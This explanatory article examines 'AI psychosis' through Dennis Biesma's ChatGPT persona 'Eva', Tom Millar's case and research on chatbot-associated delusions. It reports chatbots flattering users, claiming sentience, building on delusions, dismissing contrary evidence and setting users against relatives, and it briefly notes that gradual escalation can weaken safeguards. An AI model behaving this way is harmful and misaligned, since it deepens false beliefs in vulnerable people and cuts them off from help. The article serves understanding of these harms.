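# Dennis Biesma's ChatGPT-linked delusion and the Human Line Project support group

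## What is meant by AI psychosis?

In March 2026 The Guardian reported that Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant in Amsterdam, had lost his marriage and about €100,000 to a delusion that grew while he talked to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The report drew attention because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and because a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered similar cases from 22 countries. The press calls such cases "AI psychosis". Many psychiatrists dislike the term, though some of the people it describes prefer it.

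### How a chatbot produces its replies

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. To answer a message, the program picks a likely next word based on the conversation so far, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. PsyPost, a psychology news site, says many users forget that they are talking to a statistical engine because the conversation feels human. Some chatbots can also search the web, but the basic procedure doesn't include checking the reply against facts.

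*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of how chatbots might feed delusions, treats all chatbot behaviour as a kind of role-play. The chatbot starts every chat as a polite assistant, but because the model continues whatever text it is given, the user can steer it into a very different character, or persona, on purpose or without noticing. In Biesma's case, the persona was "Eva". Voice mode and memory can make a persona seem more real. Voice mode lets the user speak aloud and hear a spoken answer. Memory saves details from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model with the new message, so a character and a shared story can carry over from one chat to the next.

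Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise and validate its user regardless of the facts. Researchers suspect that it comes from the part of training that adjusts a model towards replies people rate highly, since people like agreement. *'I applied to be pope'*, a report by the news agency AFP on Biesma and other users, describes Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Canada who asked ChatGPT about the speed of light in April 2025. By his account, it replied that nobody had ever thought of things this way. Within weeks he was submitting papers on black holes to scientific journals. Augustin and colleagues point out that writers on the subject use "sycophancy" for confirming a belief, building on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's mood. A chatbot that only praises an idea is doing something much milder than one that adds to it.

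### Delusion, psychosis and mania

A delusion is a fixed false belief, meaning that the person keeps it despite contrary evidence. Suppose that Anna, a retired teacher, asks a chatbot to play the keeper of a lighthouse on a small Scottish island. She writes to him every evening and scolds him for not eating, but this is role-play, because she knows she is making up a story with a program. If she also gathers from the chats that the island has a real lighthouse, then checks a map, finds none and drops the idea, she has only held a mistaken belief. It would be a delusion if she became certain that the keeper was a living man, trapped inside the software, who had chosen her to free him, and no evidence could change her mind. If her sister showed her the first message, where Anna herself asked for a lighthouse keeper, Anna would reply that he must have guided her hand, treating evidence against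 her belief as support for it.

In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis explains that people hold unusual ideas with any degree of conviction from 1 to 100 per cent. Clinicians in his field rate such ideas from 0 to 6. A 1 or 2 is ordinary, a 3, 4 or 5 is a problem but leaves some room for doubt, and only a 6 is a delusion. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to judge a belief less by its content than by how firmly the person holds it, how much of the day it fills and how far it damages their life. Phones and algorithms really do track people, so a fear that would once have sounded bizarre may now be partly true.

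Girgis also holds that psychosis is irreversible once a person is fully convinced of a delusion. Doctors can manage it with medication, but the person remains at risk of relapse. It is unclear how well this fits the cases in the news, since Biesma and Millar both told AFP that they had stopped believing their delusions. Girgis might call that remission, or he might say that neither man was ever fully convinced. His research is mainly on schizophrenia, and what is true of that illness may not be true of every other condition that involves delusions.

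Psychosis, the wider term, means a loss of contact with reality. Girgis lists four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations (hearing, seeing or otherwise sensing something that is not there), disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. Engineers also use "hallucination" for false statements that a chatbot produces. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, distinguishes the two senses. If a chatbot invents a scientific paper and the user believes it exists, the user has not hallucinated in the psychiatric sense.

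Several illnesses can cause psychosis, including schizophrenia, which is the best known, and bipolar disorder. People with bipolar disorder have had at least one period of mania or a milder form of it, usually with periods of depression at other times. Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with little sleep and grand plans, and it can include delusions. Someone who quits a job to launch an app at the urging of a chatbot persona could therefore be deluded, manic or both. Doctors diagnosed Biesma with bipolar disorder, though he doubts the diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, mention the suggestion that chatbots might feed mania directly by reinforcing high spirits, impulsive acts and grandiose ideas, but this is commentary and nobody has yet demonstrated it.

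### The dispute over the name

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip, two psychiatrists in Montreal, use the phrase in the title of their paper but say they mean it strictly as a descriptive label, not as the name of a new illness. The term has still spread through the profession. Psychiatric News used it in the headline of a 2026 article, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, about a study of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre that found the phenomenon rare overall.

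In an interview reported by Pharmaceutical Technology, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who co-wrote *Characterizing the spiral*, called "AI psychosis" a possible misnomer. He said the accounts he had seen showed delusions but none of the other hallmarks of a psychotic disorder. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports him making the same point about the cases his team analysed, which lacked hallucinations and disordered thought. His colleague James MacCabe told WIRED that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name. O'Toole (2025) copied that passage to a mailing list on American English in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

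This complaint is weaker than it looks, because Girgis's definition requires only one kind of symptom, and delusions are one of the four. The American diagnostic manual, as Hudon and Stip summarise it, likewise requires one or more core symptoms. Delusional disorder, the condition that MacCabe's phrase echoes, is itself one of the psychotic disorders. So the disagreement is partly about whether "psychosis" should suggest the whole syndrome, as lay readers will probably assume, or any part of it. Morrin was also working from anecdotal reports, and a newspaper story that mentions no hallucinations is weaker evidence of their absence than an assessment by a clinician who asked about them.

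A better objection is that the label lumps different things together. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he expected a wave of such patients and never saw it, and that any case with a chatbot in it now gets the name. With Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux he has proposed sorting cases by the part the chatbot plays:

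- As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. Torous regards this as the truest form of AI psychosis, very rare and very hard to prove.
- As an amplifier, it worsens an illness the person already has, for example by keeping a patient who was managing well awake all night with a make-believe romance.
- As a co-author, it helps to develop a harmful story over time. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin.
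- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. A person who is developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

The roles can overlap, and a news report seldom gives enough medical history to tell them apart. Still, they show that the term "AI psychosis" covers several different things. Girgis says that people often also use the term for suicidal thoughts that a chatbot has reinforced, but that these are technically something else.

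The last objection to "AI psychosis" is that it seems to name AI as the cause, as "alcohol poisoning" names alcohol. A review in Lancet Psychiatry therefore recommended "AI-associated delusions", which is the most useful term for careful discussion. It means a delusion that forms or grows during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. Augustin and colleagues use "AI-associated delusions" more narrowly, for false beliefs that a user and chatbot actively build together over a long interaction. Their definition excludes a person with schizophrenia who merely fears the chatbot, and it assumes the chatbot plays a part in the delusion, although they say no reported case has established causation.

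Some of those affected do not share this caution. Millar, whom doctors twice committed to a psychiatric ward, told AFP that "AI psychosis" matches his experience: "What I went through was psychotic." Biesma uses the term too. To someone who has been through a forced admission and lost a marriage, "associated" may sound like an understatement. The popular name also points to the chatbot's role, which probably matters to a man who says that he is "not a deficient personality" and that a robot brainwashed him. His choice of words deserves respect for that reason, but it does not establish what made him ill. The Human Line Project instead speaks of "spiralling", a spiral being a delusion that someone builds up step by step in conversation with a chatbot. Relatives can use this word without a doctor's agreement and without calling anyone mad.

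### Older delusions about machines

People with psychosis had delusions about machines long before any machine could hold a conversation. In 1810 John Haslam published the case of James Tilly Matthews, a patient at the Bethlem hospital in London, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Psycho Machine*, an essay from Heidelberg University's hospital, notes that the loom's levers, valves and batteries came from the newest science of the day.

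The Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk gave such devices their usual name, "influencing machines", in *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919). The paper described patients who believed that a distant machine, usually controlled by enemies, was putting thoughts into their heads, removing others and producing strange sensations in their bodies. They could list its parts, such as "boxes, cranks, levers, wheels, buttons, wires, batteries" (quoted in the magazine *Cabinet*, 2004), but could never fully explain how it worked. In Tausk's account, patients first had experiences that made no sense to them and later came to believe in the machine as an explanation.

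The technology in delusions has changed over time. Bokhari and colleagues cite a study of Slovenian patient records from 1881 to 2000 in which delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. In an American outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology. The odds of such delusions rose by about 15 per cent a year, although the margin of error ran from almost no rise to 31 per cent. Psychiatrists call this pattern pathoplasticity. The themes of persecution and control stay much the same, while the details change with the culture. Some patients who had heard of the internet but never used it still worked it into their delusions.

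Unlike all of these, a chatbot replies. Torous can confidently tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but he cannot say that about ChatGPT. Morrin says in Pharmaceutical Technology that people used to have delusions about technology and now have them with it. Tausk's patients feared their machines, whereas the people in Morrin's cases often believed they had undergone a spiritual awakening, met an all-knowing artificial mind or found someone to love.

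Psychiatrists disagree about how much AI psychosis differs from earlier delusions. Girgis thinks the difference is only one of degree. For years, patients in his early-psychosis clinic found support for their odd ideas in online articles and videos, and a chatbot provides that support faster and in a form that is easier to take in, because it answers as a person would. Augustin and colleagues suspect a difference in kind but offer this only as a working hypothesis. The historical record cannot settle the question, because any new technology that appears in a delusion can be counted as another case of the old pattern. Bokhari and colleagues concede that their own argument is circular in this way.

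Haslam had only Matthews's word for what the air loom did to him, whereas a chat log preserves both sides of a user's conversations with a chatbot, with their dates. A clinician can use the log to check whether the user or the chatbot first brought up an idea and how it grew from there. But the clinician cannot tell from the log what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

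## What happened to Dennis Biesma?

AFP has seen transcripts of Biesma's chats with ChatGPT, but its report quotes only one sentence from them. Most of the rest comes from an interview with Biesma, published in May 2026, about two months after The Guardian's story. He was 50 by then and was describing a period when he now thinks he believed things that were not true.

### From a book promotion to "Eva"

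Biesma first used ChatGPT in late 2024, according to the Guardian. He did freelance IT work and also wrote fiction, and he thought it would be fun to ask ChatGPT to play the female main character of his latest book, a psychological thriller. He also used AI tools to make pictures, videos and songs about her, which he hoped would help sell the book. None of this was delusional, because he knew he had set up the character himself, as Anna did with her lighthouse keeper.

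Then one night the conversation became, in his words, "almost magical". AFP gives no date, but the sentence it quotes from the transcripts seems to come from about this time: "there is something that surprises even me: a feeling of that spark-like consciousness". This is the firmest evidence in the case, because it shows that ChatGPT did produce text about being conscious and that Biesma did not imagine or misremember it.

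It is much harder to tell from one sentence whether the role-play was still going on. Biesma had asked for a character from a psychological thriller, and a character startled to find herself coming alive would suit that genre. The sentence was a line of dialogue if he was still playing, but a baseless answer if he had stepped out of the story and seriously asked whether anyone was there. The word "that" suggests he or the chatbot had already mentioned a spark, though it may only be a quirk of translation, since AFP does not say which language they used. The messages just before the sentence would probably show which it was.

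Every night after his wife went to bed, Biesma would lie on the couch with his phone on his chest and talk to ChatGPT in voice mode. He says these conversations lasted up to five hours, though the average may have been much lower. If his wife went to bed at eleven, the longest ones would have lasted until four in the morning. AFP does not report how much he slept, which a psychiatrist checking for mania would want to know.

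Over the first half of 2025, the persona became like "a digital girlfriend", a phrase Biesma told AFP he was not proud of. AFP reports that his experience escalated after OpenAI released an overly flattering update that April, though by his account the attachment had already begun. AFP also reports that the chatbot chose the name Eva, which would mean it added something of its own to the character. But AFP does not name the thriller's heroine, and if she was already called Eva, the name came from Biesma.

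### The app, the divorce and the hospital

Biesma gave up his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app that would share Eva with the world. The Guardian puts his losses at about €100,000. AFP gives no total but mentions debts and the prospect of selling the family home to pay them. The Guardian's figure is plausible. If both developers worked full time at €50 an hour each, they would have cost about €16,000 a month, or nearly €100,000 over six months, not counting Biesma's lost income. AFP does not report what he paid them or how long they worked.

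Building the app does not show that he was deluded, because several companies sell chatbot companions and people put their savings into bad business ideas without being ill. It would if he built it because he was certain that Eva was a conscious being whom the world needed to meet. The story suggests this, but AFP does not state what he believed or how firmly, so he cannot be placed on Girgis's scale of conviction.

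At some point his wife asked him not to talk about the chatbot or the app at a social event. He felt that she had betrayed him and that only Eva was still loyal. His wife may have been embarrassed or trying to protect him from embarrassment. AFP does not quote her, so the only account comes from Biesma, who says he was losing his grip on reality at the time.

He then entered a psychiatric hospital involuntarily. The hospital let him keep using ChatGPT, and he filed for divorce while he was a patient there. AFP does not report whether he discussed the divorce with Eva first or, if so, what the replies were. AFP also does not report what led to his admission, or whether the staff knew how large a part the chatbot played in his life. If the staff did not know, they would have had little reason to take his phone away.

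Biesma began to have doubts only during a second, much longer stay. "I started to realise that everything I believed was actually a lie," he told AFP. AFP does not say whether he could still use ChatGPT during this stay, so it is unclear whether losing access to the chatbot helped him recover. Medication, regular sleep or the passing of time could also explain the change.

After he returned home, he attempted suicide and spent three days in a coma. He told AFP he was slowly starting to feel better, but was close to tears when he talked about the hurt he had caused his wife. He had no history of mental illness and doubts the diagnosis of bipolar disorder because the signs normally appear much earlier in life.

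### Tom Millar's case

Tom Millar, the Canadian in the same report, was 53 and had post-traumatic stress disorder from his work as a prison officer. He started using ChatGPT in 2024 to write letters for a compensation claim. After the conversation about the speed of light in April 2025, he came to believe that he had solved fusion energy, explained black holes and the Big Bang, and found the single theory of physics that Einstein had looked for. He sent dozens of papers to journals and wrote a book of nearly 400 pages.

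Millar also felt inspired by God, and with ChatGPT's help he wrote an application to succeed Pope Francis. Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected his successor on 8 May. If Millar applied while the post was vacant, he did so at most a little over five weeks after his question about light.

At his worst, Millar spent 16 hours a day with the chatbot, about three times Biesma's longest sessions. He used up his savings on things such as a $10,000 telescope. When OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025, he found a way to go back to the older one. Everyone AFP interviewed who had been through a spiral, including Millar and Biesma, compared the chatbot's praise to the dopamine hits from a drug.

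Biesma and Millar were each hospitalised involuntarily twice, and both their marriages broke down. Biesma filed for divorce, while Millar's wife left him in September 2025. But Biesma's beliefs centred on a companion, while Millar's centred on his own genius and a religious mission.

They also came out of it differently. Millar only started to question what was happening about a month after his wife left, around the time he read a news article about another Canadian with a similar experience. The article may have started his doubts, or he may have taken it seriously because he already had some. He is now broke, depressed and estranged from his family and friends. He believes people like him were unwitting subjects in a huge experiment: "Somebody was turning dials on the back end."

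AFP has seen Millar's book, so there is little doubt that he held grand ideas about physics, but his memory is the only source for the reply that he says set him off. For Biesma, there is a written record of at least a sentence the chatbot produced, but much less evidence of exactly what he believed.

### The evidence for Biesma's account

The case has less support than a web search suggests, because three of the results add no evidence about Biesma beyond AFP's report. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah printed AFP's text, and the Daily Tribune (2026), a newspaper in the Philippines, wrote its own article about AFP's findings. *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, names no one but appears to be based on the same report.

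The database entry also makes a stronger claim than the journalism it is based on. According to the entry, the chatbot's interactions "directly triggered these harms", while AFP describes the phenomenon as new and little understood. An AI system generated the entry's text, and the OECD attaches a notice that such entries do not represent its official views. Without knowing this, a reader could easily assume that an international organisation had investigated and found ChatGPT to blame.

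The only remaining sources are AFP and The Guardian. There is no known interview with Biesma in the Dutch press and no known news of him since May 2026, though either may exist.

There are good reasons to believe the outline of his story. Much of what he told AFP is embarrassing to him, and other people could easily contradict him about the hospital stays, the developers or the divorce. His family supplied the photograph that ran with the report, so at least one relative probably knew he was talking to reporters. Official records should also exist, because under Dutch law a mayor or a judge has to order a compulsory admission and a divorce goes through a court. But these records are confidential, and AFP does not mention having seen any.

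His memory is less reliable on how one event led to another. AFP gives almost no dates for events after the first half of 2025, and it doesn't date either hospital stay. Biesma is also looking back with ideas he acquired later. He calls what happened to him a "spiral", which is the support group's word, and people who share their stories in a group may come to remember them in similar ways. His account may still be true, but this is a reason for caution about the parts that best fit the common story, such as the single magical night when everything changed.

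Four missing sources could fill most of the gaps. The full chat log would show whether Biesma or the chatbot first brought up consciousness, the app and the divorce. His medical records would show what his doctors observed and whether they saw signs of mania. His wife could say when she first noticed a change in him, and whether the change came before or after the long nights with the phone. Her account matters because people who are becoming manic often don't notice it themselves. OpenAI could say whether its systems ever flagged his conversations, but it gave AFP only a general statement about safety that didn't mention Biesma.

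## How can a chatbot strengthen a false belief?

Researchers who have studied other people's chats describe a sequence that Biesma's account mostly fits, though nobody can trace his belief in Eva message by message without his full chat log. A chatbot takes on a persona, agrees with the user and produces text about its own feelings. The user gives it more time and trust, the growing conversation shapes the chatbot's replies, and other people's doubts matter less to the user. These stages overlap in real cases, and some people probably skip a few.

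### From role-play to a shared belief

Most cases begin with harmless everyday use, and the user's beliefs then drift slowly, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should count as a separate condition. Biesma began by promoting a novel, and he set up the persona himself. A persona changes which replies are likely. If Anna asks a plain assistant whether it gets lonely, it will probably reply that it is a program without feelings. If she asks her lighthouse keeper persona, it will probably reply that the winters are long, because that is how a keeper in a story would talk.

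Augustin and colleagues think that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users, gets most of the attention but explains too little by itself, so they combine it with two other tendencies. Linguistic alignment means that a chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and style. In one press report they cite, a man panicked because he could not reach "Xia", his romantic partner on Google's chatbot Gemini, and Gemini switched from its usual long replies to short sentences like his. Hyperpersonalised generation means that a chatbot makes new material out of the user's own life and ideas. Another man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. Flattery could explain why it told him "Great eye", but not why it produced references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

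Augustin and colleagues call the combination an "amplification spiral". They cite separate evidence for each tendency but say that nobody has yet shown the three together producing a delusion. They also don't explain why only a minority of users develop problems. Biesma compared the chatbot's praise to a drug, so he evidently remembers a good deal of it, but the one chatbot sentence AFP quotes contains no praise.

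That sentence does show a chatbot producing text about its own awareness, but users often prompt such text without meaning to. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points to chat logs in which a user's talk of love or sentience led the chatbot to reply in kind, and the conversation then went on much longer. If Anna tells the keeper that he seems more alive tonight, he will most likely reply, within the story, that he feels it too. She then has a written statement that seems to come from him, although her own message supplied the idea.

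Time spent with a chatbot and trust in it reinforce each other. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a paper on the clinical risks, describes users who find a chatbot helpful with work, start to trust it and move on to personal or philosophical questions, partly because they have less fear of being judged. A chatbot can also continue a conversation indefinitely, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or irritated. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot, which would take two months at Biesma's maximum of five hours a night. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, a study based on interviews with people who had experienced such spirals, the chatbot's approval sometimes made it seem an "intellectual authority". Some of those interviewed lost sleep or money.

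Biesma's long nights and his decision to hire two developers fit this pattern. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* treats it as equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. Someone who is becoming manic, for example, sleeps little and has a lot to say, and can talk to a chatbot at any hour.

A long conversation also changes the chatbot's replies. The program writes each one using its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Nicholls and colleagues note that the original ChatGPT's window held only about 3,000 words, so the program soon lost access to the start of a conversation. Some models can now take in hundreds of times as much. Eva probably could not have stayed the same character for months without a longer window and the memory feature. But the window also contains the chatbot's own earlier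 replies, and the model tends to continue the patterns in them. If the last 200 messages treat the lighthouse keeper as a living man, the model is unlikely to suddenly reply that he is fictional.

People who try to get around a chatbot's safety rules exploit the same property. They start with harmless requests and escalate in small steps, so that each reply makes the next one more likely. Users like Biesma aren't trying to do this, but Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a long delusional conversation can weaken the safeguards in a similar way. However, some of the newer models they tested gave more careful replies as the conversation grew longer.

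By this point friends and relatives may seem less credible than the chatbot. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study that simulated such conversations, describes a phase in which users cut themselves off from outside views and treat the chatbot as their only confidant. Sometimes the chatbot's replies encourage this isolation. The man with the receipt switched off a printer he shared with his mother, and she got angry. According to press reports quoted by Augustin and colleagues, the chatbot called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

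Biesma's belief that only Eva was loyal shows how a relative can lose credibility, though he may have formed it without the chatbot's encouragement.

### The Lancet Psychiatry review

Much of this picture comes from *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, the review by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues that recommended the term "AI-associated delusions". It proposes a path from first use, through a gradual change in what the person is willing to believe, to action in the real world. The review is based on 20 cases, all from media reports. An earlier version, *Delusions by design*, appeared online in 2025. Scientific American counted 17 cases in that version, and *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) traces them to news articles from April to June of that year.

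The recurring themes were revelation, a conscious or divine chatbot, and love. A news report by Rachel Sim instead groups the delusions as grandiose, romantic or paranoid. Biesma's story combines a conscious chatbot with a romance, while Millar's is about revelation. None of these themes is new to psychiatry, but Morrin and colleagues think co-creation is new. In co-creation, the user offers an idea, the chatbot develops it and the user builds on the result.

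Other writers have compared co-creation to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on the delusion of someone close to them. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor. In the classic condition, a dominant partner already holds the belief and passes it on, but a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. The delusion forms during the conversation because neither the user nor the chatbot challenges it.

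The safeguards in *Delusions by design* are mainly for people who already know they are at risk of psychosis. A patient could write an advance statement while well, telling the chatbot what to do if old warning signs return, much as some patients already do for their doctors. The chatbot would have personal instructions, check in with the user periodically and follow a plan for getting help if things got worse. Sapatkin mentions a message patients write to themselves, to anchor them if they start to lose touch with reality.

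These ideas are sensible, but the review calls for trials of them and does not report any results. The safeguards probably would not have helped Biesma. He had no history of mental illness, so he would have had no reason to write an advance statement and no earlier warning signs to include in it.

The cases are weak evidence about causes. Journalists choose dramatic stories, and milder cases seldom reach a newspaper. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a later paper that Morrin co-wrote, places clinical delusions at the severe end of a range that starts with much smaller shifts in belief. The 20 stories also cannot show how common the problem is. *Delusions by design* says it is unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability, though Biesma's story seems to be an example.

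The literature also has fewer independent sources than it has papers. Morrin co-wrote the review, the paper on the amplification spiral and the experiment with long conversations, and Nicholls worked on two of the three. Agreement among these papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

### How agreement alone can lead to certainty

News stories cannot show whether a chatbot's agreement is enough to entrench a false belief, or whether the user must also reason badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model. The user in the model is an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the correct way in probability theory to revise a belief given new evidence.

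Suppose the question is whether vaccines are safe, and the true answer is yes. The user starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times out of ten.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
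3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user revises her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (60 divided by 40). She becomes 99 per cent sure that they are dangerous once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred, because most of the evidence points to the truth.

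Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Significantly more users became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood when one reply in ten was sycophantic than when none were. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became that sure. The paper cites a measured sycophancy rate of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm than a sycophantic one. The harm comes from a feedback loop. When chance makes a user lean towards the falsehood, she voices it more often and counts the chatbot's agreement each time as new evidence.

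In the simulations, a chatbot that never made anything up reduced the effect but didn't remove it, because true replies can still be chosen to please. In the model, the chatbot chooses each reply from two pieces of true evidence. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her if at least one piece points that way, which happens 64 per cent of the time. When she says that they are safe, she hears evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16 per cent of the time. While she is undecided, these average out at 40 per cent, the same as from an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so often enough that most of the true facts she hears support that belief.

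Warning the user also reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. She did well against a chatbot that nearly always agreed, because the pattern was easy to spot, but she was still at greater risk when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Against a warned user, a chatbot that selected true facts did more harm than one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, also suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

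The "Cause" in the paper's title applies to its model. The simulations show that sycophancy can be enough to mislead a careful person under certain assumptions, but not that it was enough in any actual case. One assumption is that the user has no other source of information. Biesma had his wife, at least until he stopped trusting her. The simulated user also starts out 50 per cent sure of the false belief, but few people would give even odds that a character they invented is alive. Someone who began only 1 per cent sure would need a surplus of 23 misleading reports to reach 99 per cent, instead of 12.

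More importantly, an ideal reasoner is never deluded in the psychiatric sense, because she would change her mind if someone showed her enough good evidence. The model can explain how a person becomes very sure of something false, but not why Anna would treat her own first message as proof that the keeper had guided her hand. It also leaves out romance, lost sleep and abnormal mood, any of which may have mattered in Biesma's case.

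### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

The update cannot explain how Biesma's use started, because he had been talking to ChatGPT since late 2024. AFP's timeline suggests that it may have made things worse. The worst version was in general use for only a few days, so any lasting effect on him would need some further explanation. Gushing replies from those days may have stayed in his chat history or in ChatGPT's memory and influenced later ones, although nobody has shown this. Millar's case is also uncertain, because he asked about the speed of light in April, and unless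 he did so in the last days of the month, the reply came from an earlier version.

GPT-4o remained unsafe for such users after OpenAI withdrew the update. Nicholls and colleagues chose to test the original version from May 2024, almost a year older than the flattering one, and it still gave high-risk replies to delusional messages. The April episode is better seen as an extreme case of a tendency that existed before and after it.

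### What 19 users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about real conversations. The logs came from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, or from their relatives. Some answered a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

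Five members of the team read samples from all the logs and worked with a psychiatrist to develop a list of codes, which they narrowed from 53 to 28. Each code describes something a message may contain, such as a user treating the chatbot as a person or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini. For each code, Gemini processed a message along with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 usually counted as a match, but some codes, including those about self-harm and violence, required at least 9.

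The researchers then checked 560 of the labels, 20 for each code. Half were for messages that Gemini had flagged and half were for messages chosen at random. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer, which matched the majority's 77.9 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.57 against the human majority, while the raters scored 0.61 with one another. Gemini came close to the human score partly because the raters often disagreed.

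Results differ widely between codes, which the overall score doesn't show. The table gives the main results and the number of Gemini's flags that most of the human raters accepted. Each user counts equally in the averages.

| What the message contained | Average share of messages | Flags that humans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement from the chatbot | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribing grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
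| Chatbot claiming or implying sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks solid, but the one for grand significance looks less reliable because the human raters rejected nine of the 13 flags. If they rejected the same proportion throughout the logs, the true share would be nearer 12 per cent than 37.5. Thirteen messages are far too few to correct the published figure properly, but they are enough to cast doubt on it. The raters also agreed poorly with one another on this code, perhaps because it is hard to say where a generous compliment becomes a claim of historic importance.

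All 19 users in the study treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it in at least five messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This supports the idea that users lead chatbots to make these statements, though it doesn't show that users intend to.

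Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, but people who are enjoying a conversation are more likely both to say something affectionate and to keep talking. The calculation also pooled all 19 users without adjusting for how much each of them usually wrote. If the users who fell in love had long conversations about everything, the same result would appear even if romantic messages had no effect.

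Some of the logs resemble Biesma's story. One participant started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Moore and colleagues do not name the participant, and nothing identifies the person as Biesma. They excluded logs in languages other than English, so if Biesma talked to Eva in Dutch, he could not have been in the study. Another participant showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that knowing the truth had put them in danger.

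The logs also include 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, all of which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Moore told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the cause was a mismatch between what developers trained chatbots to do and how people use them, more than an evil machine. Deferring to the user and keeping a conversation going make a chatbot a good assistant, but chatbots have no good way to slow down a conversation that is spiralling.

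The sample limits what these findings can prove. The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it is unsurprising that the remaining logs contain delusions. The study recorded no formal diagnosis for most participants. Of the messages whose model is known, 81 per cent came from GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to other chatbots.

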